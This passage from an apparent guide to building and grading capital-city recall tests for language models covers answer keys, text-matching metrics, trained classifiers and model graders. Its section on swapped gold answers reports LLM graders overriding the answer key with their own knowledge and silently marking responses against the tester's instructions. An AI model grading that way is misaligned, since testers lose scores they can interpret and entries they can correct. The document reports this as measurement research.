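How the key treats countries with more than one capital matters more for what the tester can learn. Dropping these countries is quick and fair, but it removes some of the few questions that a strong model might get wrong. Accepting several answers keeps them in the test but makes them very easy. For example, a model with no knowledge of Sucre can get full marks for Bolivia by answering La Paz, and a model that guesses a large South African city has a good chance of naming one of the three capitals (though Johannesburg would still be wrong).

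Rewording the question keeps it hard and gives it one answer. The answer to "Which city is the seat of Bolivia's government?" is La Paz, and the answer to "Which city does Bolivia's constitution name as the capital?" is Sucre. However, these questions test slightly different facts from the template, and the extra words may help the model. Mentioning the constitution, for example, hints that the obvious answer may be wrong. Reworded questions also don't work in experiments that need identical wording across countries, where it is better to drop the ambiguous items.

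For an ordinary test of recall, the best approach is probably to reword where a precise term exists, accept several answers where no wording would settle the matter, and drop a question only if neither works. Eleven rows of the finished key might look like this:

| Question | Gold answer | Also accept | Last change since 2000 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | – | – | One undisputed capital |
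| Which city is South Africa's administrative capital? | Pretoria | Tshwane | – | Divided functions: ask for one |
| Which city does Bolivia's constitution name as the capital? | Sucre | – | – | Divided functions: ask for one |
| What is the capital of Switzerland? | Bern | Berne; "none in law" | – | No legal capital: use the seat of government |
| What is the capital of Nauru? | Yaren | "No official capital" | – | No legal capital: use the seat of government |
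| In which city does Israel's parliament sit? | Jerusalem | – | – | Disputed status: ask for an agreed fact |
| What is the capital of Burundi? | Gitega | – | 2019 | A move counts once it takes legal effect |
| What is the capital of Indonesia? | Jakarta, until a decree names Nusantara | – | 2022 (law passed) | A planned move doesn't count |
| What is the capital of Equatorial Guinea? | Ciudad de la Paz | City of Peace; Djibloho; La Paz; Malabo if the model's training text ends before 2026 | 2 January 2026 | Recent move: allow for training date |
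| What is the capital of Kazakhstan? | Astana | Nur-Sultan | 2022 (name only) | Former name of the same city |
| What is the capital of Cameroon? | Yaoundé | Yaounde | – | Spelling variant |

Tshwane is the municipality that contains Pretoria. The date column shows which rows to recheck before the next run and which answers an older model may have learned in an earlier form.

### Sorting the wrong answers

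Sydney and Lima both score zero as answers for the capital of Australia, but they are different mistakes. A model that answers Sydney has linked Australia to one of its cities and is wrong only about which one is the capital. An answer of Lima shows no sign of any knowledge of Australia. If a model's wrong answers are usually the country's largest city, the tester can also predict where it will fail next, which isn't possible with random errors.

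Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied this kind of mistake in people and in models. They paired the capitals of 22 countries and 40 US states each with a wrong city. In 42 of the pairs, the wrong city was the largest in the country or state, which they call the "intuitive" answer. An example is Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. In the other 20, such as Marseille for France, they didn't expect the wrong city to tempt anyone.

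The researchers asked 56 Americans to type the capitals for the 42 tempting pairs without looking anything up. GPT-4o then labelled each response as correct, intuitive, another city in the same place, not sure, or other. It was told to ignore small typos, so "Philladelphia" for Pennsylvania counted as intuitive.

For the models, Hu and colleagues looked at what happens before the answer comes out. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and they estimated at each layer how likely each city would be as the next word if the model stopped there. They gave 18 models, with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, prompts such as "The capital of Illinois is" and calculated

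log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago)

at every layer, using the first piece of each name. A positive result means that the model favours the capital.

On the tempting pairs, their smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the famous city throughout. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the famous city in its middle layers and switched to the capital later. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital throughout. On the other 20 pairs, all three favoured the capital throughout. Across the full set of models, a famous rival generally delayed the point at which the model settled on the capital, but the delay was shorter in larger models. Measures taken across the layers also helped predict human accuracy and signs of difficulty, such as response time, better than the final output alone did.

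Hu and colleagues also measured how strongly a model favoured the wrong city before switching to the right one. If the difference falls to −2 in a middle layer and ends at +3, this "change of mind" is 2. If the difference never goes below zero, it is 0. Mid-sized models tended to have the highest values, even for pairs without a famous rival, so fame can't be the whole explanation. The experiment compared only two cities at a time, so it shows Chicago competing with Springfield inside a model, but not how often the model would answer "Chicago".

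Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used a five-option multiple-choice test of 500 facts of 20 kinds, including capitals. A small English-only model got 68.8% right when the wrong options were drawn at random from answers to the same kind of question, and 55.2% when they were chosen to be close to the truth. For capitals, the close options included the country's largest other city, the capitals of neighbouring countries and cities with similar names. The percentages cover all 20 kinds of fact, so they don't show how much of the drop came from famous cities alone. They do suggest that some correct answers to the easier version came from knowing roughly where a place is.

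For a capitals test, a few more labels than Hu and colleagues used are helpful:

| Label | Example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right under another rule | La Paz for Bolivia | The key defines "capital" differently |
| Outdated | Bujumbura for Burundi | The model learned an older answer |
| Famous non-capital | Sydney for Australia | The model links the city to the country but lacks the fact |
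| Another city in the country | Perth for Australia | A weaker version of the same mistake |
| City elsewhere | Atlanta for Georgia | The model confused two places, or guessed |
| Abstention | "I'm not sure" | The model declined to answer |

To apply these labels consistently, the key needs to store each country's former capitals and famous non-capitals. One rival per country isn't always enough. In an example that Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Marrakesh is the intuitive answer for Morocco, and Casablanca counts as just another city. But Casablanca is Morocco's largest city, and it should have been the intuitive answer under the definition they used for their 42 pairs.

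Some cities also fit two labels. Lagos is Nigeria's largest city and was its capital until 1991, so a model that answers "Lagos" may be repeating an old fact or picking the best-known name. These two explanations are easier to tell apart for Brazil, because its former capital is Rio de Janeiro and its largest city is São Paulo, which has never been the national capital.

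## Grading by comparing text

The cheapest way to grade is to have a short program compare each response with the gold answer in the answer key. It can grade thousands of responses in seconds and gives the same grades every time. But it compares letters and words, not meanings, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because of a missing hyphen, and it can sometimes mark a wrong answer correct.

### Exact match, token F1 and containment

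The program first puts both texts in lower case and removes punctuation and articles. Exact match then accepts a response only if it is identical to the gold answer or one of its aliases.

Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the response's words that also appear in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that also appear in the response, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

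F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the key has several aliases, the program calculates F1 for each one and keeps the highest.

For "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which has five words when articles are not counted, precision is 1/5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.33. "Sydney, not Canberra" has three words, so its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.50. The wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter. When the gold answer is a single word that appears once in the response, F1 depends only on the response's length and equals 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of words, not counting articles.

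Containment gives full credit if the gold answer appears anywhere in the response, so it accepts both sentences. The table shows how the three methods grade some other capitals, assuming the key has no aliases.

| Gold answer | Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0 | 0.33 | Pass |
| Canberra | Sydney, not Canberra | 0 | 0.50 | Pass |
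| Washington, D.C. | Washington | 0 | 0.67 | Fail |
| New Delhi | Delhi | 0 | 0.67 | Fail |
| San Salvador | San José | 0 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Yaoundé | Yaounde | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Port-au-Prince | Port au Prince | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The clean-up causes the last failure by deleting the hyphens, which turns the gold answer into the single word "portauprince". That has no word in common with "port au prince". Replacing hyphens with spaces fixes this, and stripping accents from both texts fixes the Yaoundé failure. The clean-up can also remove too much, as when it turns "Hepatitis A" into "hepatitis" because it treats the A as an article.

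Other languages need different rules. In Turkish, "in Ankara" is "Ankara'da", which the usual clean-up turns into "ankarada", so it doesn't exactly match "ankara". In *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026), the researchers chose a grading rule for each type of answer before testing any model, and tried the rules on the expected answers first. This is a sensible precaution, because if a correct answer fails, the fault must be in the grading.

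### When responses get longer

Token F1 penalises extra words, so a change of prompt can look like a change in ability. In an extreme case from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered questions about long records of conversations with an average F1 of 18.7% under one prompt and 52.9% under another that demanded terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to wordiness. It also gives "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40 against the gold answer "Sweden". Removing "the" before scoring would have raised that to 0.50, so F1 scores from two papers may not be comparable unless both cleaned up the text in the same way.

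Containment avoids the penalty, so testers often prefer it for chat models. Wang and colleagues compared it with human grades for four language models. The two agreed on 90% to 92% of responses to TriviaQA and 80% to 85% of those to Natural Questions. TriviaQA's long lists of aliases probably explain part of the gap. Containment rarely accepted a wrong answer. Most of its errors were correct answers marked wrong, such as "September 8, 2010" when the gold answer was "8 September 2010".

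How reliable containment is depends on the experiment. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 139 trivia questions that a small model, Mistral-7B, had answered wrongly twice, then told it the correct answer. By containment, 72% of its responses were correct when the user simply stated the answer, and 71% when the user presented it as a note from a search. When another language model graded the full responses, those figures fell to 55% and 25%. Mistral often repeated the correct answer only to reject it, as in "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". This should happen less often in an ordinary closed-book test, where nobody gives the model the gold answer, but a model that hedges with "either Sydney or Canberra" would still pass.

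Programs also differ in how they check whether a response contains the gold answer. Those that don't require whole-word matches will find "Lima" in "climate". Some accept a match in either direction, so a response also passes if it appears inside the gold answer. This rule correctly accepts "Washington", but it also accepts "City" for Guatemala City. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) regraded answers to 35,821 questions without the reverse match. The score of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell by 1.5 percentage points, but the score of a version trained with the paper's own method fell by only 0.3, so the looser rule had understated how much the training helped.

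Researchers still use these methods, often together. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), for example, counts an answer as correct if it contains the gold answer or has a token F1 of at least 0.8. Under that rule, "Sydney, not Canberra" counts as correct and "Washington" counts as wrong.

### What exact match missed in 2023

The best-known study of these failures is *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023). They drew 301 questions at random from the open version of Natural Questions, which leaves out the documents, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Ten systems searched Wikipedia. The other two were InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answering closed-book with two different prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and the other put 64 sample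 questions with their answers before it.

Two members of the team judged every answer using a search engine, without knowing which system had written it or whether it was the gold answer. They disagreed on 202 answers, and a third person settled those.

Without examples, InstructGPT scored 12.6% under exact match, the lowest score of the 12. The human judges gave it 71.4%, the same as R2-D2, one of the strongest search systems. With the 64 examples, InstructGPT scored 33.9% under exact match and 75.8% with the human judges, who ranked it first. The examples raised its score by 21 points under exact match and by about four with the judges. They probably helped mainly by showing the model how short an answer should be.

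In all, exact match had rejected 493 answers that the judges accepted.

| Why exact match rejected a correct answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995" |
| The question has a list of possible answers | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| More or less specific than the gold answer | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
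| Other causes, mainly ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers | About 14% | "K'iche" stored as Mexico's largest ethnic group |

A capitals test with a careful key should have few problems of the second and fourth kinds. Patterns can handle many of the others. For example, "Yaound[eé]" covers both spellings in one entry. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this approach on 444 old TREC questions whose keys already used patterns. Pattern matching ranked seven systems in almost the same order as human grading, but its scores were still 9.9 points too low on average.

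### Answers that are less specific than the key

People disagree about whether a less specific answer is correct. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted either "1960" or "July 4, 1960" as the date when the US flag gained its fiftieth star. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) set a stricter rule in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. An answer can replace the gold answer only if it leaves out nothing relevant and adds no misleading or excessive information. A response can therefore be more specific than the gold answer but not less.

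*CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts rules for judging answers from American quiz tournaments and the television show *Jeopardy!*. If a question asks where the Eiffel Tower is, "Europe" is wrong when the gold answer is "France", but "France" is acceptable when the gold answer is "Europe". The rules also allow "1945" when the gold answer is "Sep 2, 1945", if the question asks what year the Second World War ended. Token F1 ignores the question, even though the question determines which details are relevant.

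No F1 cut-off can accept "Washington" and reject "Delhi", because both score 0.67 in the earlier table. A strict tester could reasonably want to do this, since Washington is the everyday name of the US capital, while Delhi is the larger city that contains New Delhi. The opposite problem occurs in *VākQA* (2026), a set of spoken questions in Telugu. One gold answer names the broad region that cyclones affect, and the response lists the states in that region. The two can mean much the same thing but share few or no words.

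F1 is less precise than it looks. Bulian and colleagues found that among answers with any overlap, people accepted a similar proportion whether F1 was high or low. For example, "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim about computing. Grading answers as right or wrong with F1 also requires a cut-off, which affects how often the grades match those of human graders. On 1,688 answers to a reading test, Li and colleagues found 303 disagreements with human graders at a cut-off of 0.3, 51 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7.

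It is better to settle these cases before the test. The question can specify the level of detail, as SimpleQA's "what year" does, and the key can list each shorter form the tester will accept.

### Trained equivalence classifiers

Bulian and colleagues also trained a small model to decide whether one answer can replace another. To get realistic near misses for its training, they split the training questions of SQuAD, the older reading test, into five parts. They trained five question-answering models, each on four of the parts, and had each model answer the questions in the remaining part. When an answer failed exact match, people compared it with the gold answer. They judged about 70% of these answers acceptable.

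BEM, short for "BERT matching", was trained on those 9,090 judgements. BERT is an older language model, better suited to labelling text than to writing it. BEM takes the question, the gold answer and the response, and predicts whether a person would call the two answers equivalent. Including the question raised its accuracy in one test from 89.3% to 90.7%. Adding the passage that contained the answer lowered its accuracy, perhaps because most of the passage was irrelevant.

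On new pairs of non-identical answers, BEM matched human judgments 90% of the time. Token F1 matched them 76% of the time with a cut-off of 0.5, and 83% with a cut-off tuned on the training data. Exact match rejects all such pairs, which was correct for 55% of them.

BEM did less well on the answers that Kamalloo and colleagues collected. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match rejected, BEM rejected 217. InstructGPT, which the team prompted to grade the answers, rejected 149, and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both BEM and InstructGPT could also be too lenient. When InstructGPT answered the questions without being shown examples, 47 of its wrong answers contained claims that the judges couldn't support. As graders, BEM accepted 18 of these answers, InstructGPT 30 and GPT-4 nine.

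A classifier can also fail when the questions differ from its training data. On the cause-and-effect reading test that Li and colleagues used, BEM's grades differed from human graders' on 702 of 1,688 answers, far more than token F1's did at any of the three cut-offs. BEM accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday", apparently because the words are close in meaning. Sydney and Canberra are also close in meaning, so anyone using BEM for a capitals test should first check that it can tell them apart.

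Li and colleagues built a much smaller classifier, CFMatch, which takes up less than a megabyte. It applies logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to the words in the question and answers and to the answers' F1, precision and recall. It graded about 10,000 responses in 14 seconds, compared with two seconds for exact match and ten minutes for a BERT classifier on a graphics processor. But on 371 difficult rulings from *Jeopardy!*, none of the methods the team tried agreed with the experts more than 40% of the time, whereas accepting every answer would have agreed 68% of the time.

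More training data seems to help a lot. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a similar classifier on about a million answers labelled by a large language model. Eleven people who labelled a sample of about 3,200 answers agreed with the large model 97.5% of the time. On HotpotQA, a reading test whose questions draw on more than one passage, the classifier agreed with the large model's labels on 90.8% of answers, compared with 75.6% for the text-matching program and 89.6% for a prompted model with 12 billion parameters. The classifier takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop. However, the paper tested it on multiple-choice, reading and mathematics questions, so its accuracy on closed-book questions about capitals is unknown.

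### Text matching and model graders on the same responses

In newer studies, prompted model graders usually come much closer to human judgement than text matching does. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people grade 1,288 answers from eight models to questions from four reading tests. The correlation with the human grades was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for the best model grader. For answers that were places, the grader's correlation fell to 0.77. The models had reasoned in writing before they answered, which tends to lower exact match scores. On one of the tests, Mixtral scored 0.1% by exact match and 60.6% according to the best grader.

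Asking for short answers doesn't necessarily close the gap. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer 3,471 English questions about India in no more than five words. Containment still gave scores 17 to 25 points lower than a model grader did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six, scored 62.0% by containment and 86.9% by the model grader. Its gap was only four points on law, where many gold answers are dates, but 29 on history. Part of the gap arises because many Indian words have several accepted English spellings. For instance, the key had "Waghnakh" for a weapon that others spell "Vagh Nakh". Nobody checked the model grader against people, so some of the gap may come from its leniency.

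Even so, the two methods ranked the six models almost identically. Only Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini, which the grader scored about two points apart, swapped places. *CUS-QA* (2025) found something similar on questions whose answers were mostly names. Simple measures of text overlap had correlations above 0.85 with human judgement when comparing whole systems, but the correlations were generally lower for individual answers. Text matching may therefore be enough for a tester who only wants to know which of two models is better, but probably not for one who wants to study particular mistakes.

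The ranking is also less reliable when some models write longer answers than others or ignore the requested format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ranked 36 models on multiple-choice tests, and Qwen-3 32B fell 18 places when they switched from the large model's labels to text matching.

When a question asks for a list, the grader has to check every item. In *ListQA* (2026), a model grader agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items, more often than a method based on overlapping text did.

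### When exact match is the better choice

Exact match works well if the tester can force short answers, the set of possible answers is closed, and the list of aliases is complete. A test of national capitals can meet all three conditions. Exact match also has advantages over a model grader: it costs almost nothing, anyone can rerun it years later and get the same grades, and the tester can trace any grade to an entry in the key. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) supports the point about short answers. A token-F1 cut-off was nearly as good as a language model at deciding which of a model's answers meant the same thing when the answers were short names, but it did much worse when they were full sentences.

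Forcing short answers can also introduce errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to finish with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. On the reading tests, the smallest Llama 3 model lost 18 points because the program couldn't find an answer in that format, while the largest lost almost nothing. It makes sense to count such failures separately, because they don't show that the model lacks the fact. Some are the tester's fault. In Tran's experiments, Llama-3-8B didn't stop at the end of its answer, and cutting off the extra text changed 9% to 19% of its grades on follow-up questions.

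A tester can combine text matching with a model grader. If the key is right, an exact match is almost always a correct answer, so only the responses that don't match need another look. Ho and colleagues used a model grader for those alone, and the scores were nearly the same as when it graded everything. Text matching can also help check a model grader. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), researchers used it to flag 34 suspicious cases among 200 that a model had already graded. They read those and ten others and found one grading error, in which the grader had treated two South African football stadiums as the same place.

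For the 195 capitals, the tester could ask the model to reply with only the city's name, replace hyphens with spaces, strip accents, and apply exact match. A strong model will probably leave few enough failures to read by hand. The program can label some of them by comparing them with the former capitals and famous non-capitals stored in the key. If a failure turns out to be a valid name that the key lacks, the tester should add it and regrade every model, since earlier runs may have marked the same answer wrong.

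## Grading with a second language model

If a test asks for 195 capitals, a person can read the few responses that exact match rejects. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so running ten models on it produces more than 43,000 responses, many of them full sentences. Few people have time to read them all, so testers usually have a second language model grade them.

### What the grader receives

The grader is an ordinary chat model with a long prompt. In their prompt, Wei and colleagues explain the three grades, work through examples, and end with the question, the gold answer and the response. The grader replies with one letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted.

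The examples all use one question, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The gold answer is Malia and Sasha. "Malia" alone is incorrect because it presents half the answer as the whole. A response that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child's name is "not attempted". "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because the extra name contradicts the gold answer.

Other rules keep the grader from being too strict. If the gold answer is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city, "San Francisco" is enough. The same rule should let "Washington" pass for "Washington, D.C.", but it doesn't settle whether "Delhi" is acceptable for "New Delhi", so an answer key for capitals still needs to specify that. The grader must also ignore typos in people's names. Wei and colleagues don't mention typos in place names, which would matter more for questions about capitals.

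Numbers had to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. If the gold answer is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct because they round to it, and 113k is incorrect. One example in the prompt contradicts this rule by marking 1.75 correct for a height of 1.73 metres.

### The revision for SimpleQA Verified

To find weak points in this prompt, Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models, ran the grader ten times on each at a temperature of 2.0, and read the responses whose grades varied most. Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses its words, and 2.0 is high enough that a response near the border between two grades will probably get both.

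Four kinds of response caused most of the trouble:

- correct answers with extra information, or with a correction to the question
- numbers close to the gold answer
- claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
- vague replies, such as one that described a television character's long career without giving the number of years

For numbers, Haas and colleagues wrote an accepted range into the gold answer. For example, the gold answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and responses from 8,199 to 8,365 are now accepted, so 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. Of the 201 answers they sorted, 89 still had to match exactly, mainly because they were counts of 50 or fewer. Another 84 got a margin of about 1%, and 12, mostly very large numbers, got about 5%. The other 16 were codes or errors. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4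 on the same 1,073 questions.

They also told the grader to judge only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and to ignore the rest unless it contradicts the gold answer. A response may now mention several candidates as long as it gives one as its final answer, and the grader judges that one. If there is no final answer, the grade is "not attempted". Wei and colleagues had used such a list of guesses as an example of an incorrect response.

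Applied strictly to five responses about the capital of Australia, the two sets of rules give these grades:

| Response | Original SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra, but I'd want to double-check." | Correct | Correct |
| "Canberra. The government moved there from Sydney in 1927." | Unclear | Correct |
| "It could be Sydney, but my answer is Canberra." | Incorrect | Correct |
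| "Either Sydney or Canberra. I'm not sure which." | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "Probably Sydney." | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The response about 1927 contains a mistake, because the government moved from Melbourne. The original prompt is inconsistent about such cases, so two runs of the same grader could easily disagree. One rule forbids any incorrect information in a response that hedges or guesses, while another counts a response as incorrect only if it contradicts the gold answer.

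Plain answers such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same grade under both prompts, so the choice of prompt matters most for models that hedge or write at length. Moving a list of guesses from "incorrect" to "not attempted" doesn't change a model's overall accuracy, but it raises its accuracy on attempted questions. Scores are therefore comparable only if the grader used the same prompt.

### How often graders agree with people

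Wei and colleagues informally checked their grader by reading 100 correct responses, 100 incorrect ones and 100 abstentions. They disagreed with the grader on two of the 300, an error rate of 0.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.2% to 2.4%). The grader's error rate on GPT-4o's responses may be somewhat higher, because abstentions are probably the easiest responses to grade, and they made up a third of this sample but only 1% of GPT-4o's responses.

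The audit of the answer key provides a second estimate of how often the grader wrongly rejects matching answers. The grader accepted 944 of the third trainer's 1,000 answers and wrongly rejected another 15. If all 944 matched, it rejected 15 of 959 matching answers, or 1.6%.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared GPT-5's grades with those of one human annotator, using 50 responses from each of five models for each kind of question. The two agreed on 98.0% of responses to questions with a single answer, 99.3% where any of several answers was acceptable, and 100% where the question was too vague to answer and the model should have asked for clarification. Because the study used only one annotator, it doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed.

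In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two annotators grade 400 answers that five systems gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The annotators looked up the facts themselves, without seeing the answer key, and disagreed on 44 answers. A third annotator settled the disagreements, and the team set aside 16 abstentions and undecidable cases, which left 384 answers.

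| Grader | Average error on wrong answers | Average error on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, the trained classifier | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Model grader, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

A yes-or-no grader has two error rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. The model grader rejected a fifth of the correct answers, far more than the earlier checks would suggest. Much of this is due to the answer key. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, and a grader that relies only on the key will reject many of these. On 624 answers from earlier stages of the project, the model grader wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the key was incomplete, and wrongly accepted only five. A model grader is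 therefore nearly always right when it accepts a response, but its rejections may be due to faults in the key.

FactForm is the team's attempt to fix this. It accepts any response that matches the key. For any other response, a model consults a short note compiled from Wikipedia and fills in a fixed form, which a program turns into a score. The model that searches for the note never receives the response, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence what it finds. FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones, and it cost about four times as much per answer. The plain model grader was still more accurate on answers labeled correct in the dataset. A tester with a short list of questions, such as ones about capitals, would probably do better by completing the answer key.

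The gold answer is still worth giving to the grader. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six models judged answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 97.5% of the answers known to be correct when they had the gold answer, but to only 73.3% when they didn't. The same answer could also get a different rating when the judges saw what other models had said about the question, with some judges becoming harsher and others more lenient. A grader for short factual questions should therefore receive only the question, the gold answer and the response.

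### Adding errors on purpose

Another way to test a grader is to add known amounts of error to a correct answer and check whether the grader's score falls. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of errors. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well each grader ordered the versions. Here, tau is −1 if the score always falls as errors are added.

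Six open-weight models scored between −0.70 and −0.86 when asked to grade the whole answer. Methods that split an answer into claims and checked each one scored better, between −0.94 and −0.96. The models were fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be narrower with current graders.

These results also provide little evidence about three-way grading of short answers. One question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged versions of the answer get dates and other details wrong but still mention British rule. A grader following the SimpleQA Verified rules ignores extra material, so it should mark all three correct. Only the fourth, which mentions Spanish rule, gets the answer wrong. Claim-by-claim checking is more useful when a tester wants to grade a model's reasons as well as its answer.

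### Swapping the gold answer

All these checks assume that the grader follows the key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing gold answers with false ones. They had 13 models grade answers to up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, using the original SimpleQA prompt.

For each question they had the original gold answer and a swapped one. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence response to match each. If the question were about Australia's capital, with Lima swapped in for Canberra, the four pairings would be:

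| Gold answer | Response | Grade that follows the key |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Correct |
| Canberra | "The capital of Australia is Lima." | Incorrect |
| Lima | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Incorrect |
| Lima | "The capital of Australia is Lima." | Correct |

Lee and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for the original and the swapped gold answers. With N questions and two responses to each,

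accuracy = number of grades that follow the key / 2N

A grader that always follows the key scores 100% whether or not the gold answers are swapped. When they are swapped, a grader that marks everything incorrect scores 50%, and one that ignores the key and grades by the true answer scores 0%.

They swapped the answers in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, as with Lima. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 had written, much like Sydney. They dropped any plausible swap that one of the 13 graders considered correct. The results for SciQ, a set of science questions, show the largest drops:

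| Grader | Random swap: original → swapped | Plausible swap: original → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% is the average of two very different figures. When the gold answer was a random swap, it rejected the true response 85.5% of the time, as the key required, but accepted the response that matched the key only 14.0% of the time. It therefore marked about 86% of responses incorrect whether or not they matched the key. Llama-3.3-70B usually graded against the key, accepting the true response in 58% of cases and rejecting the matching one in 70%.

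Several results suggest that the graders' own knowledge caused this. Lee and colleagues also collected questions that a grader had answered differently from the key, and replaced the key's answer with the grader's. The drop nearly vanished, so altering the key is not enough to cause it. Drops were larger when the swapped-in answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change often. Capitals are famous and rarely change, which probably makes graders especially likely to ignore the key on questions about them.

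Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the gold answer reduced its drop on randomly swapped SciQ answers from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason in writing first increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it helped with plausible swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which written reasoning had changed a correct grade to an incorrect one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge. In one, the key and the response both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the response incorrect.

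Larger models weren't reliably better graders, but models trained to reason before answering usually were. The "think" version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on randomly swapped SciQ answers, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. It isn't clear why training a model to reason would help when asking GPT-4o to reason made it worse.

Random swaps often produce absurd errors, such as Lima for Australia, that real keys seldom contain. Plausible swaps are closer to real mistakes, and on those GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points, depending on the dataset, while GPT-5 lost at most 1.3. This is probably a small problem for a tester using a strong recent grader, but cheap graders are popular for large test runs and may be much more prone to it.

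### When the key is out of date

Suppose an old answer key lists Bujumbura as the capital of Burundi, and a model answers "Gitega", the current capital. A grader that follows the key marks this answer incorrect. Someone who cares only about this response would prefer a grader that overrides the key and marks it correct.

A grader that trusts its own knowledge over the answer key can make errors when the key is more recent than that knowledge. If it learned that Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea, it may reject the answer "Ciudad de la Paz". It may also override the tester's deliberate choices. If the tester has decided to use the capital named in Bolivia's constitution, the gold answer is Sucre, and a grader that accepts only La Paz will mark that answer wrong.

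Overriding the key also makes scores hard to interpret. Two graders with different training data will correct different entries, so they can give the same responses different scores, and readers can't use the published key to work out how either grader reached its score. Graders will mostly correct entries about well-known facts, while mistakes in a key are more likely to survive in entries about obscure ones. If the grader and the tested model learned the same false answer, the grader may accept it even though the key is right.

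When a grader marks "Gitega" correct without flagging the mismatch with the key, the tester also doesn't learn that the Burundi entry is out of date. It is better for the grader to follow the key and separately flag any gold answer that looks wrong or incomplete, for example in its own output field. A person can then check the flagged entries, correct the key and regrade every model.

Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, benefited similarly from making graders explain each verdict. While developing their test of English and Kiswahili, they noticed that many models were giving the same valid synonym and getting no credit for it, because the key didn't list it and the graders had been told to allow only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing.

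### Using several graders

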